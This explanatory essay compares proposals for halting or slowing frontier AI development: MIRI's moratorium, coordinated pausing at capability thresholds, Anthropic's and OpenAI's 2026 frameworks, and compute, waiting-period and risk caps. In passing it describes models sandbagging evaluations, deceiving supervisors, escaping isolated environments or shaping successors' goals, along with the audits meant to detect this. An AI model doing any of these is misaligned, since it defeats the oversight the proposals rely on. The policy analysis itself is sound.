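Barnett and Scher would lift the halt once humanity had "justified confidence" that developing advanced AI would not cause catastrophe. They think this could take years, decades or even centuries. Because that confidence must be justified, a company's faith in its own safeguards would not be enough. But they do not specify how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

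Scher and colleagues give some possible conditions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of success, and experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and a cautious international project to carry out development under global monitoring. World leaders might want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power as well.

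Much AI use and research would remain legal during the moratorium. People could still use existing chatbots, and researchers could train small models without permission. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and other specific applications could continue. The technical body could also authorise training runs above the ceiling for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars. Barnett and Scher expect the list of permitted activities to grow as scientists understand AI better.

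The main objection is that the exit standard may never be met. Barnett and Scher concede that the field lacks "even a theoretical roadmap" for solving the known safety problems with confidence, and they expect that there are other problems nobody has found. A halt could make the search harder, because if the most important failures appear only in more capable models, banning those models removes the best evidence about how to prevent them. Amodei objects to a pause in 2023 on similar grounds. Even after scientists were satisfied, any member of the executive council could veto a loosening of the limits.

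Supporters reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if alignment research goes well. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially, and that leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths. They do not want to rely on AI models to speed up safety research, because models capable of solving the problem might already be too dangerous to trust. Barnett and Scher's position implies that humanity should not build superintelligence unless it becomes confident that it can do so safely.

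That answer is consistent, but it depends on the first two steps of the argument. Someone who thinks extinction is likely, and that no one would get a second try, can reasonably accept centuries without superintelligence. If they thought the risk was much lower, they would have to weigh everything that more capable AI might have done for people in that time, including those who would die waiting.

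The halt could also end before anyone meets the standard. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty may not last long enough, because a country outside it, or a secret project inside it, might continue development. Leaders could then have to choose between keeping the ban while someone else builds superintelligence and abandoning it to build their own.

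## The case for pausing at capability thresholds

Under a moratorium, people would give up more capable AI before anyone had shown that the next model was dangerous. Supporters of a staged pause would rather wait for that evidence. Alaga and Schuett worked out an early and detailed scheme of this kind at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and published it as *Coordinated pausing* on 30 September 2023. That was about a week after the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter would have ended. Three years later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published similar proposals within hours of each other.

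### Why wait for a threshold

When a developer pauses at a capability threshold, it does so because testers have seen a particular model do something dangerous. The developer therefore knows what to fix, and safety researchers can study the model itself. Under MIRI's treaty, nobody would have trained that model. Alaga and Schuett think extra time for safety research may be one of the main benefits of their scheme, and especially valuable because researchers could run experiments on models that pose real dangers. Much of the earlier safety research was theoretical or used toy models.

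Waiting for a threshold before pausing also sacrifices little while models are safe. If no model reaches the threshold, development continues, and people get whatever medicines and tools the new models help to produce. This makes the policy easier to agree on. Someone who thinks the fears are exaggerated can accept a rule that they expect never to apply, and someone who expects a dangerous model next year can accept it because they expect it to bring a halt then. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 98 percent agreed that the leading developers should test for dangerous capabilities, and 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. However, those who agreed may differ widely on which capabilities are dangerous enough to require a pause.

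Companies would also have a reason to prepare early. If a developer needs eight months of security work to meet the standard for resuming, starting that work five months before its model reaches the threshold would cut its pause from eight months to three. And if one company's failed test also stops its rivals, each company has a reason to share safety research with the others.

Finally, a company can work towards ending a staged pause. MIRI objects that each restart is a new gamble. Supporters can reply that the restarted run will face its own tests and stop again if it fails them, but this works only if the tests catch the danger in time. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they expect, because nobody has tried the scheme.

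### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Developers or outside testers first evaluate every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping someone develop a biological weapon. A model "fails" if it shows such a capability. Alaga and Schuett want the bar for failure to be very high because a pause is so disruptive, but they also want it low enough to catch every dangerous model. They don't specify where to set it.

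When a model fails, its developer stops training it and postpones scheduled runs. The halt covers reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. The developer also keeps the model off the market, stops work on similar models, and restricts access to those it already sells. It stops publishing related research so that others can't quickly copy the capability. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether it should also stop doing the research. Since no company can restrict a model that anyone can download, they propose that participants keep the weights of their frontier models private.

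The other developers then learn of the failure, perhaps from the developer concerned, a public announcement or a shared auditor, and pause their own similar models. This step is meant to address the likelihood that a capability found in one model will soon appear in others like it. But "similar" could refer to a model's design, size, training data or compute, and Alaga and Schuett leave the choice to later research. A narrow definition would exempt most rivals from pausing, but under a broad one a single failed test could stop the whole industry.

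During the pause, the developer contains the model, for instance by cutting it off from outside networks, and guards its weights against theft. It works out why the model failed, tries to make it safer, and adds controls on who can use it and for what. Some of this work conflicts with the halt, because fine-tuning and training on human feedback, which developers often use to make a model safer, can also make it more capable. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and compute for safety work and capping any gain in capability that results.

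Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the one that started the pause, with harder and more varied tests. If one threshold served both purposes, work on a model close to it could stop and start with every small change. They expect the decision-maker to need some discretion. The process repeats each time a model fails.

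### Four versions, from voluntary to compulsory

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who alerts other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who approves the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody in particular; results are public | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
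| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contract penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor they share | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start. Companies would publish their test results before releasing a model, giving outsiders time to object. But a company could run the tests in a way that kept its model below the threshold, and public pressure might fade if pauses were rare. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions.

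Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a binding contract and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. Alaga and Schuett doubt that companies would sign. Even if they did, a company with a very profitable model might break the contract and pay the penalty. One variation would require any company joining the Frontier Model Forum to promise to pause. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body, in 2023.

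With a mutual auditor, every participating company faces the same tests and promises not to resume paused work without the auditor's permission. Alaga and Schuett think this version comes close to the "sweet spot" between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. Companies would still have to trust one organisation with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars. If they hired different auditors, the auditors might disagree about what counts as a failure, and a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up. Testing is also risky because evaluators have to try to bring out the behaviour they fear.

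Required pausing puts the scheme into law. A regulator could investigate and fine companies, and an elected government would have a say in the decision. Alaga and Schuett think governments should eventually do this, but they worry that the law would take too long to pass, that companies would lobby to weaken it, and that officials might hesitate to use it.

### The obstacles

Alaga and Schuett say the scheme could fail because agreements between competitors might break antitrust law, or because pauses might be hard to enforce. Besides fines, they suggest that cloud companies could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off computing power to a developer that ignored one. This would have little effect on a developer with its own data centres.

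An auditor also has to know that the model it tested is the one the company uses. The version of GPT-4 that outside auditors tested differed from the one OpenAI released. A computing provider could compare digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights, but companies keep updating models after release, so a match at release is little evidence that the model is the same six months later. A company could also train its model to do well on the tests without making it safe. Keeping some tests secret would make this harder.

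A pause could be misused or wasted. A company in the lead might falsely report that its model had failed an evaluation in order to hold back its rivals, which is one reason Alaga and Schuett want open evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. Developers might also spend the pause improving their methods on small models, then apply all the improvements at once when it ended, so capability could jump just as everyone relaxed. Alaga and Schuett would therefore restrict capabilities research as well as deployment during a pause.

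They were less worried about investors, trade secrets and disagreement over which tests to use, and were "cautiously optimistic" overall. This was in 2023, when companies could still treat the scheme as a plan for later models.

### Amodei's power to block training

Anthropic's proposals have moved towards the compulsory version. Its June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would not cover a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

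By November, Amodei was asking for the authorities to have power over training as well. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines five principles for a law on frontier AI. Two of them would let the authorities stop a training run, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

One of these principles covers testing and auditing. A government agency, or a third party it licensed, would test models, and the authorities could block the release, training or internal use of any model that posed an unacceptable risk to society. They would have to follow a clear procedure but would still judge each case separately.

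Amodei's threshold rule, which he calls pacing the frontier, would let regulators block the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security did not match its capability (La Nación, *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*). A company could learn the standard in advance and prepare for it, which a case-by-case judgement of "unacceptable" risk would not allow.

Amodei's remaining principles would mostly provide information or time. Companies would assess the risks when they began training a frontier model and again when they began using it internally. Evaluators embedded in the companies would check their safety work, and companies would wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one.

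Amodei had suggested something similar in September. A developer whose model reached a threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing the model further or deploying it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Amodei also considered limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI, but thought companies could get around these more easily than tests of a model's behaviour.

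Amodei's outline is closest to Alaga and Schuett's required pausing, with one large difference. In their scheme, if one company's model fails a test, work on similar models stops everywhere. Amodei's standard would block only the model that failed to meet it, so a rival could apparently keep training a similar model until that one failed too.

### OpenAI's moving limit

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. The more familiar of its two principles would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would concern monitoring, because OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable.

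Altman and Brockman would use perplexity together with other evaluations to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

Their other, more unusual principle is to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. They would apply this limit even to perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. A company could therefore pass every safety test and still have to wait. The limit could rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable.

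Altman and Brockman leave society to decide how much more intelligent than people AI should be, a question no laboratory test can settle. This puts them closer to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which demands public support, than to Alaga and Schuett. But Altman does not expect a limit on AI's intelligence to matter immediately. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he wrote that monitorability and alignment would constrain progress first, and he called the limit a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

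Altman and Brockman's plan resembles a pausing agreement, but most of those details are missing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they do not specify where the first limit lies, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They want the companies to agree on shared standards and give governments no particular role, whereas Amodei wants a law.

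OpenAI has a good reason to want coordinated pausing. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies were working to comparable standards. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the other companies would have been alerted to the pause and obliged to stop similar work.

### A worked example

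The following case is invented, including its companies and numbers. It combines Amodei's power to block training with Alaga and Schuett's system of alerts.

A company called Alder is pretraining a model. An outside auditor tests a saved copy each time the run has used another tenth of its planned compute. In one test, the model tries to take over a mock corporate network without human help. A year earlier, the regulator set the threshold at 3 successes in 20 attempts. The model had no successes halfway through the run, but at 60 percent it has 5.

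Alder saves the weights and stops the run that day. It may not apply reinforcement learning to the model, release it, or let staff use it for ordinary work. Alder also stops training a second model with almost the same design and postpones a larger run planned for the spring.

Much of Alder's work continues during the pause. The company still sells its older models, which scored zero on the same test, and uses the idle chips to serve more customers. Small research runs can go ahead if they don't aim to reproduce the capability. The auditor and a few dozen Alder employees may study the paused model on isolated computers.

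Alder has 24 hours to tell the regulator, which then tells two rivals, Birch and Cedar, what kind of capability appeared and roughly how much compute it took, but not how Alder trained the model. The regulator gives them a week to have their own models tested, which is one way to settle what "similar" means. Birch stops because its model succeeds 4 times, while Cedar, whose model never succeeds, continues but tests more often. The regulator also publishes a short notice, and Alder tells software makers about any real security holes its model found.

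Red teamers first test the most the model can do. They give it better tools and more time, and train one copy specifically for hacking, since someone who stole the weights could do the same. Other testers try to get past the safeguards by posing as security consultants or by splitting an attack into innocent-looking requests. A separate team tries to steal the weights and checks whether the model can get out of its isolated environment.

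To resume training, Alder submits a safety case arguing that nobody can steal the model and that it cannot act outside the training environment. The model still has the capability, so Alder must show that its protections are good enough, including for the model it will have later in the run. Greenblatt makes this point about Anthropic's security tiers in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, saying that the security for one tier has to suffice until a model reaches the next. Alder's regulator therefore approves training only up to 80 percent of the run, with twice as many tests along the way.

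Release needs a separate safety case, because customers could misuse a model that is perfectly safe inside the company. Suppose the red team makes 300 serious attempts to get help with an attack, and all of them fail. If each attempt really had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the probability of 300 failures would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

The regulator can be fairly confident that the success rate is below 1 percent, at least for attacks like the red team's. But criminals can try far more than 300 times, so Alder must also show that it detects repeated attempts and closes the accounts behind them.

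Alder's pause has no expiry date, so if the evidence never arrives, the model stays locked away. Alder could go back to the copy from halfway through the run and train it on different data, although the hacking skill might return as the model got better at programming. It could also abandon the model. If Birch meets the standard first, it restarts and Alder falls behind.

If no company meets the requirement for continuing, they all eventually stop at about the same level, and the staged pause becomes a moratorium. Unlike MIRI's version, it would begin after dangerous models exist, so someone would have to guard or destroy their weights. Alaga and Schuett accept that stopping a training run may not be enough if the model is already too dangerous, or if making it safe requires a fundamentally different approach to AI. By then, Alder would have spent a great deal on a model it couldn't sell,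 and would have a strong incentive to argue that the threshold was wrong.

### Who can move the threshold

A company that sets its own threshold can change it just before complying would become expensive. It will usually have a respectable reason, since tests go out of date and the first version of a threshold may well be badly drawn. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company was correcting a real problem or avoiding the expense.

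The same problem affects the end of a pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic's recent delay to its next training run, complains that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough and that nobody outside can check the dates. That delay was voluntary and no threshold triggered it, but a staged pause under a company's own policy would have the same weakness.

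A company can also keep a threshold but require safeguards that are too weak when a model reaches it. Greenblatt disputes the argument that the dangers at certain Anthropic thresholds, including those for weapons and automated AI research, don't depend on model theft. He thinks a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research considerably. If he is right, the security Anthropic requires at those thresholds is too weak.

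Altman and Brockman would raise OpenAI's limits as confidence in safety increases, which makes it more important who decides to raise them. Like the 2023 letter, they leave open whose confidence would count.

The best reply is to have someone else set the thresholds in advance. A shared auditor could refuse permission to restart, or a regulator could refuse it under a law the company could not rewrite. Alder would then have to persuade someone who would not profit from the model. An auditor would need secure funding, because one that relied on Alder's fees would have a reason to be lenient.

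The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's call for compulsory risk assessments and tests but doubts that they would have "teeth". He notes that the major companies already test their models, and that a determined company could satisfy the wording of a requirement while ignoring its purpose. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept a separate internal policy. A power to block training would give a failed test a consequence, but Amodei's thresholds can't be written into law until they have values.

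Legislators and regulators can also move a threshold, and companies will lobby them to do it. They would at least have to act in public, and changing a statute would probably take longer than a company could keep a run on hold. Overly rigid rules would cause other problems, since a lasting definition of "dangerous capabilities" is likely to be very hard to write, according to Alaga and Schuett. One compromise would be to let the regulator update the tests at any time but apply any looser standard only to training runs that had not yet begun.

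Amodei's outline adds two protections. He wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with regulations. A company that persuaded a federal regulator to loosen a threshold could still face a stricter one from a state, and a lawsuit if its model caused the harm the original threshold was meant to prevent.

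## The case for slowing development without stopping it

Under a threshold rule, a company can train as fast as it likes until a model fails a test. Supporters of pacing think the speed is itself dangerous, because testers, security teams and legislators may still be studying a model that its developer has already replaced twice. Supporters would let training continue but limit how fast frontier models advance, so that these groups can deal with one model before the next arrives.

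An early version of this idea appeared in *Excessive AI growth rate yields little socio economic*, an Alignment Forum post written after the release of GPT-4. It proposed keeping growth in training compute below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, so the largest training runs could grow by up to 58 percent a year (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58), doubling about every 18 months. On that schedule, OpenAI would have released GPT-4 in March 2029, six years later than it did. The post, which had little to do with losing control of AI, argued that the delay would have cost the economy little because companies take years to replace workers, however good the software is.

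The 2026 case for slowing development depends on a feedback loop. Once models do much of the research, each can make the next one arrive sooner, but the people checking them don't speed up to match. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that progress would still seem fast even if companies slowed down. Anthropic had warned in June that if models can build their own successors, the methods people use to secure, monitor and shape them will matter much more.

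### The employees' statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of the frontier companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would require, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

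That day the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees accounted for 533 signatures, OpenAI employees for 330, Google employees for 191 and Meta employees for 62. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later reported a total of 1,324. The signatories were a small minority of staff at their companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, of 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind.

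The signatories were unusually senior. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, while xAI was conspicuously absent.

The signatories agreed on the request but disagreed about almost everything else. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the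 world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who signed as Vie McCoy, promised to fight any permanent pause.

Some critics suspected the signatories of advertising their products or seeking regulation that would suit their employers. O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. But a person who wanted a ban and a person who expected never to use the tools could both sincerely sign. The statement is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but weak evidence that they want to use it.

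### Limits on computing power

About a week later, AI Futures Project published four tentative ways to slow development. The group would start with the simplest rule and move towards better ones that are harder to run, using either the second or the third but not both. It assumes the US government would enforce them.

The first is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. AI Futures Project regards it as a stopgap and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away. An auditor would have to confirm that every chip was idle or working for a real customer. A company could cheat by having a friendly outside firm use its model to generate training data, or to run practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and then send back the results. The group would therefore make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside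 and not to train on customers' data or on records of their use. The auditor would also have to check what goes into later training runs. The group thinks protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

The second option allows training to continue with a small share of a company's computing power. If a company with 100,000 identical chips had to devote at least 70 percent of its computing power to outside customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research, it would have at most 5,000 chips left for making models more capable. Those chips would have to cover the experiments, the training runs and any AI agents doing the research.

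The obvious way for a company to cheat is to call its capabilities research "safety". Much research is a mixture of the two, and the company knows far more about its own experiments than a regulator does. AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results, rather than ask auditors to tell the two apart. A company that used its safety chips to find a better training method would pay for the whole experiment and then have to give the method to its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company published what it ran.

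Full publication might make the safety research worse. A company would not want to run experiments on its production code if it had to publish it, and results from substitute code may not carry over to the models it sells. As a compromise, the group proposes starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough that companies would do little harm if they used all of it on capabilities. Companies could withhold some code with advance approval, such as code that would reveal a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. The minimum would rise towards 25 percent once the arrangement was producing safety results without too much progress in capabilities.

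The safety research would also advance capabilities somewhat. In its calculations, the group assumes it would help as much as another 5 percent of computing power, which in the example is equivalent to using 10,000 chips for capabilities instead of 5,000. A fixed percentage also doesn't limit the total computing power used for capabilities. If the company built enough data centres to have 300,000 chips, its 5 percent would grow from 5,000 chips to 15,000.

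For that reason the shares would have to change as models improved. AI Futures Project suggests that the government track capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and raise the minimums if the score climbs too fast. A company might then train its model to do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors could check for this by training the model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges, and by using other AI models to search the company's records for signs of it.

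### Limits on which models may do research

The third option deals with the feedback loop directly. Companies could train any model they liked, but they would have to wait at least nine months after training ended before using it for AI research. By then customers would probably have been using the model for some time, so the public would see each new capability before it affected the company's research. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage that research or shape its successor to share its goals.

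The nine-month lag also has a political attraction. It slows the feedback loop a great deal if the loop is strong but has little effect if models don't speed up research very much, so people who doubt the loop have less reason to object.

An auditor would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research. This is hard because an engineer might use a new model to fix a data-processing program that both serves customers and feeds training runs. Companies could also abuse an exemption for safety work by labeling other research as safety research, and AI Futures Project would drop the exemption if this proved too easy. Alternatively, companies could do their safety research only on computing power covered by the publication rule.

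In his second essay, Amodei proposes a shorter and narrower version of this, a legal minimum waiting period of 60 to 90 days that the responsible agency could extend. It would apply only to models much more capable than their predecessors. Diario TI reports that he accepts AI as an aid to developers, and that the wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The wait would also give human researchers time to study a new model before anyone relies on it to build another.

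Anthropic's trial pause lasts 14 days from the end of training. Mynavi News reports that it covers models that advance the state of the art, and that staff may still use them for safety and security research during the pause, once the company has found them safe for internal use. Amodei says the company may lengthen the pause, but for now it is less than a quarter of the minimum he wants for everyone. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the gap to the pressure of balancing safety against investors' demands for new models. Anthropic also describes its voluntary measures as experiments, so it could shorten the pause too.

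A simple calculation shows when a wait makes a difference. Suppose that each model needs its immediate predecessor's help, and that building it takes *B* days once that help is available. With a waiting period of *W* days, the number of generations in a year is:

365 ÷ (*B* + *W*)

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
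| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A fixed wait between model generations slows development more when models are built faster. If building a model takes six months, a 14-day wait hardly changes anything, but if it takes five days, the same wait removes about three-quarters of the generations. Even if models could build their successors instantly, a 14-day wait would allow only about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four.

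The calculation may overstate how much the rule slows development. Staff can keep working with the previous model during the wait, so research continues and the next generation may take less time once the wait ends. The rule also limits the number of steps a company takes but not their size, and four enormous improvements in a year could be worse than twelve small ones.

To enforce the wait, an auditor would need to know when training finished, how much more capable the new model was, and which model carried out each piece of research. A company could evade the wait by declaring a model finished and then continuing to improve it, by releasing a series of upgrades each slightly too small to count as "much more capable", or by describing capabilities research as safety work, which Amodei's version exempts.

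A slowdown based on public release dates would be easier to check, because anyone could see whether a company had complied. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a minimum gap between each company's frontier releases, starting at two weeks and growing by two weeks each time. With a 12-week cap, the gap would stop growing at the sixth release. But like a ban on releases, the rule would not cover unreleased models that speed up research inside a company.

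### A monthly limit on risk

AI Futures Project's fourth option, which it thinks might be ideal, limits risk instead of speed. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking power from humanity. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a cap, perhaps 1 percent a month.

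This would let companies choose how to be careful. A company could use a training method that was safer but ten times less efficient, or restrict what its agents could do without human approval. It could speed up when it had a strong safety case. If the company caught a model trying to influence its successor's goals, withdrawing that model would be sensible, but a compute limit gives the company no particular reason to do so.

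The 1 percent figure comes from an illustration, not a measurement. The group imagines 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It supposes that regulation could reduce the total chance of an AI takeover during that period from 75 percent to about 40 percent. If three companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the total would be close to that:

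1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42 percent

A monthly cap on risk doesn't limit the total, however. If caution stretched those 18 months to three years and all three companies stayed at the cap throughout, the total risk would be 66 percent. To keep the total from rising, a regulator would have to lower the cap as the period grew longer. AI Futures Project admits that even 1 percent is "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

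Assessors would need to know how the company uses its models in research, what it plans to train next, what it would do if a model turned out more capable than expected, and whether its managers would follow that plan. thezvi doubts that evaluators have that much access now. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them access like an employee's, but he thinks the companies have not fully delivered it, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

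The estimates are the easiest part to manipulate. A company has a strong incentive to persuade the assessors that its models are safe, and nobody can check an estimate of 0.8 percent against a record of past takeovers. An official could also use the process to punish a company the government disliked, or accept a bribe to approve one it favoured, and either decision would look like an ordinary difference of judgement. A compute rule is easier to verify, since an auditor can at least count the chips. A monthly cap may also give companies too little reason to fund research that would take several years to reduce risk.

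### Why slow down instead of stopping

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a halt: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers work, so taking time to work more carefully reduces it. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it is possible, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. He would also like Amodei to say whether he would want a pause if every relevant country joined it.

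AI Futures Project gives more practical reasons. Under a slowdown, companies keep earning money and researchers can use increasingly capable models to work on alignment, which is one reason the group most wants extra time late in the process. Starting early would let regulators learn to administer the rules before the rules were urgently needed. The LessWrong post draws a comparison with arms control. New START gave the United States and Russia seven years to reach its limits, and rivals may accept gradual, mutual restraint more easily than a sudden stop. If one side cheated, the others could speed up again.

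The group is confident that governments should slow development aggressively once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin aggressive slowing today, but all want to start with trials, such as a small minimum share for published safety research.

Supporters of a moratorium think slowing development only delays the danger. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, building it in 2031 instead of 2029 still produces something nobody can control. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, answered Amodei's November essay by calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", and has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Nate Soares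 of MIRI made a similar objection to the employees' statement, which listed developing security measures as one use for extra time. He thinks human security measures would be futile once recursive self-improvement had really begun.

The objection is strongest against rules that only count days or chips. Suppose evaluators find on day 80 that a new model deceives its supervisors, and they still can't explain why on day 90. Under a fixed 90-day wait, the company could use that model to develop its successor the next day. Amodei's version would let the agency extend the wait, and he would separately let regulators block models whose safety falls short. But an agency that kept extending the wait until the evaluators were satisfied would be running a staged pause on the model's use in research. The risk cap works similarly, because a company that couldn't get below 1 percent would have to stop.

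Moratorium supporters would still object that these safeguards depend on someone recognising the danger in time. Those who favour pacing can reply that slower development gives evaluators more time to recognise it. Whether that is enough time depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, which no one can account for when setting a speed limit in advance.

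## The case against any pause

People who reject even a temporary halt usually give several reasons at once: delay costs lives, researchers need frontier models to learn how to make AI safe, nobody should have the power to stop training, and a country that stops will fall behind one that doesn't. Most of these reasons are stronger against a moratorium than against a staged pause, but the fear that large companies will shut out small ones is stronger against a staged pause. Someone can accept several of these reasons without opposing every halt. Amodei cites AI's benefits and the threat from authoritarian states when he rejects a pause, yet he wants regulators to be able to block training runs.

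### Delay has victims

If more capable models would help cure diseases, some people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, a former biologist, says he thinks AI will probably lead to many more drug candidates reaching regulators, with larger effects and fewer safety problems. Some would treat diseases that nobody has ever treated successfully. He doesn't estimate how many lives these drugs would save, so anyone estimating how many people would die because of a pause has to make some assumptions.

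Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that treatments developed with AI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, and that a pause delays the treatments by exactly its own length. A six-month pause would then cost 300,000 lives. To save as many people as it cost, out of the 8 billion now alive, it would have to lower the chance of human extinction by:

300,000 ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.004 percentage points

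The answer changes a great deal with the length of the pause and the size of the benefit:

| Deaths AI would prevent | Length of pause | Lives lost to delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 6 months | 300,000 | 0.004 points |
| 1 percent | 30 years | 18 million | 0.2 points |
| 50 percent | 6 months | 15 million | 0.2 points |
| 50 percent | 30 years | 900 million | 11 points |

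The last row of the table is a problem for supporters of a moratorium. MIRI's researchers argue that a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. But by the table's figures, if AI could prevent half of all deaths, this risk would not justify a 30-year halt, even one that removed the risk completely. They could reply that the table counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and anyone who gives those generations much weight will accept a far longer delay.

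The table probably overstates the harm of a short pause, because treatments might be delayed by less than the length of the pause. Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and he expects AI to overload that process unless governments reform it. If regulators already had a long backlog of promising drugs, a six-month gap in training would delay few of them. Governments could also make the reforms he suggests during the pause, such as accepting computer simulations in place of some animal tests.

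A staged pause causes no deaths in this way until a model reaches the threshold, and even then companies can keep selling older models to drug researchers. A moratorium starts to do harm as soon as it prevents a useful model from being built. MIRI's draft treaty would exempt specialised work on drug discovery, which reduces the harm, but Amodei is thinking of general-purpose models much more capable than any the treaty would allow.

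### Researchers learn safety by building

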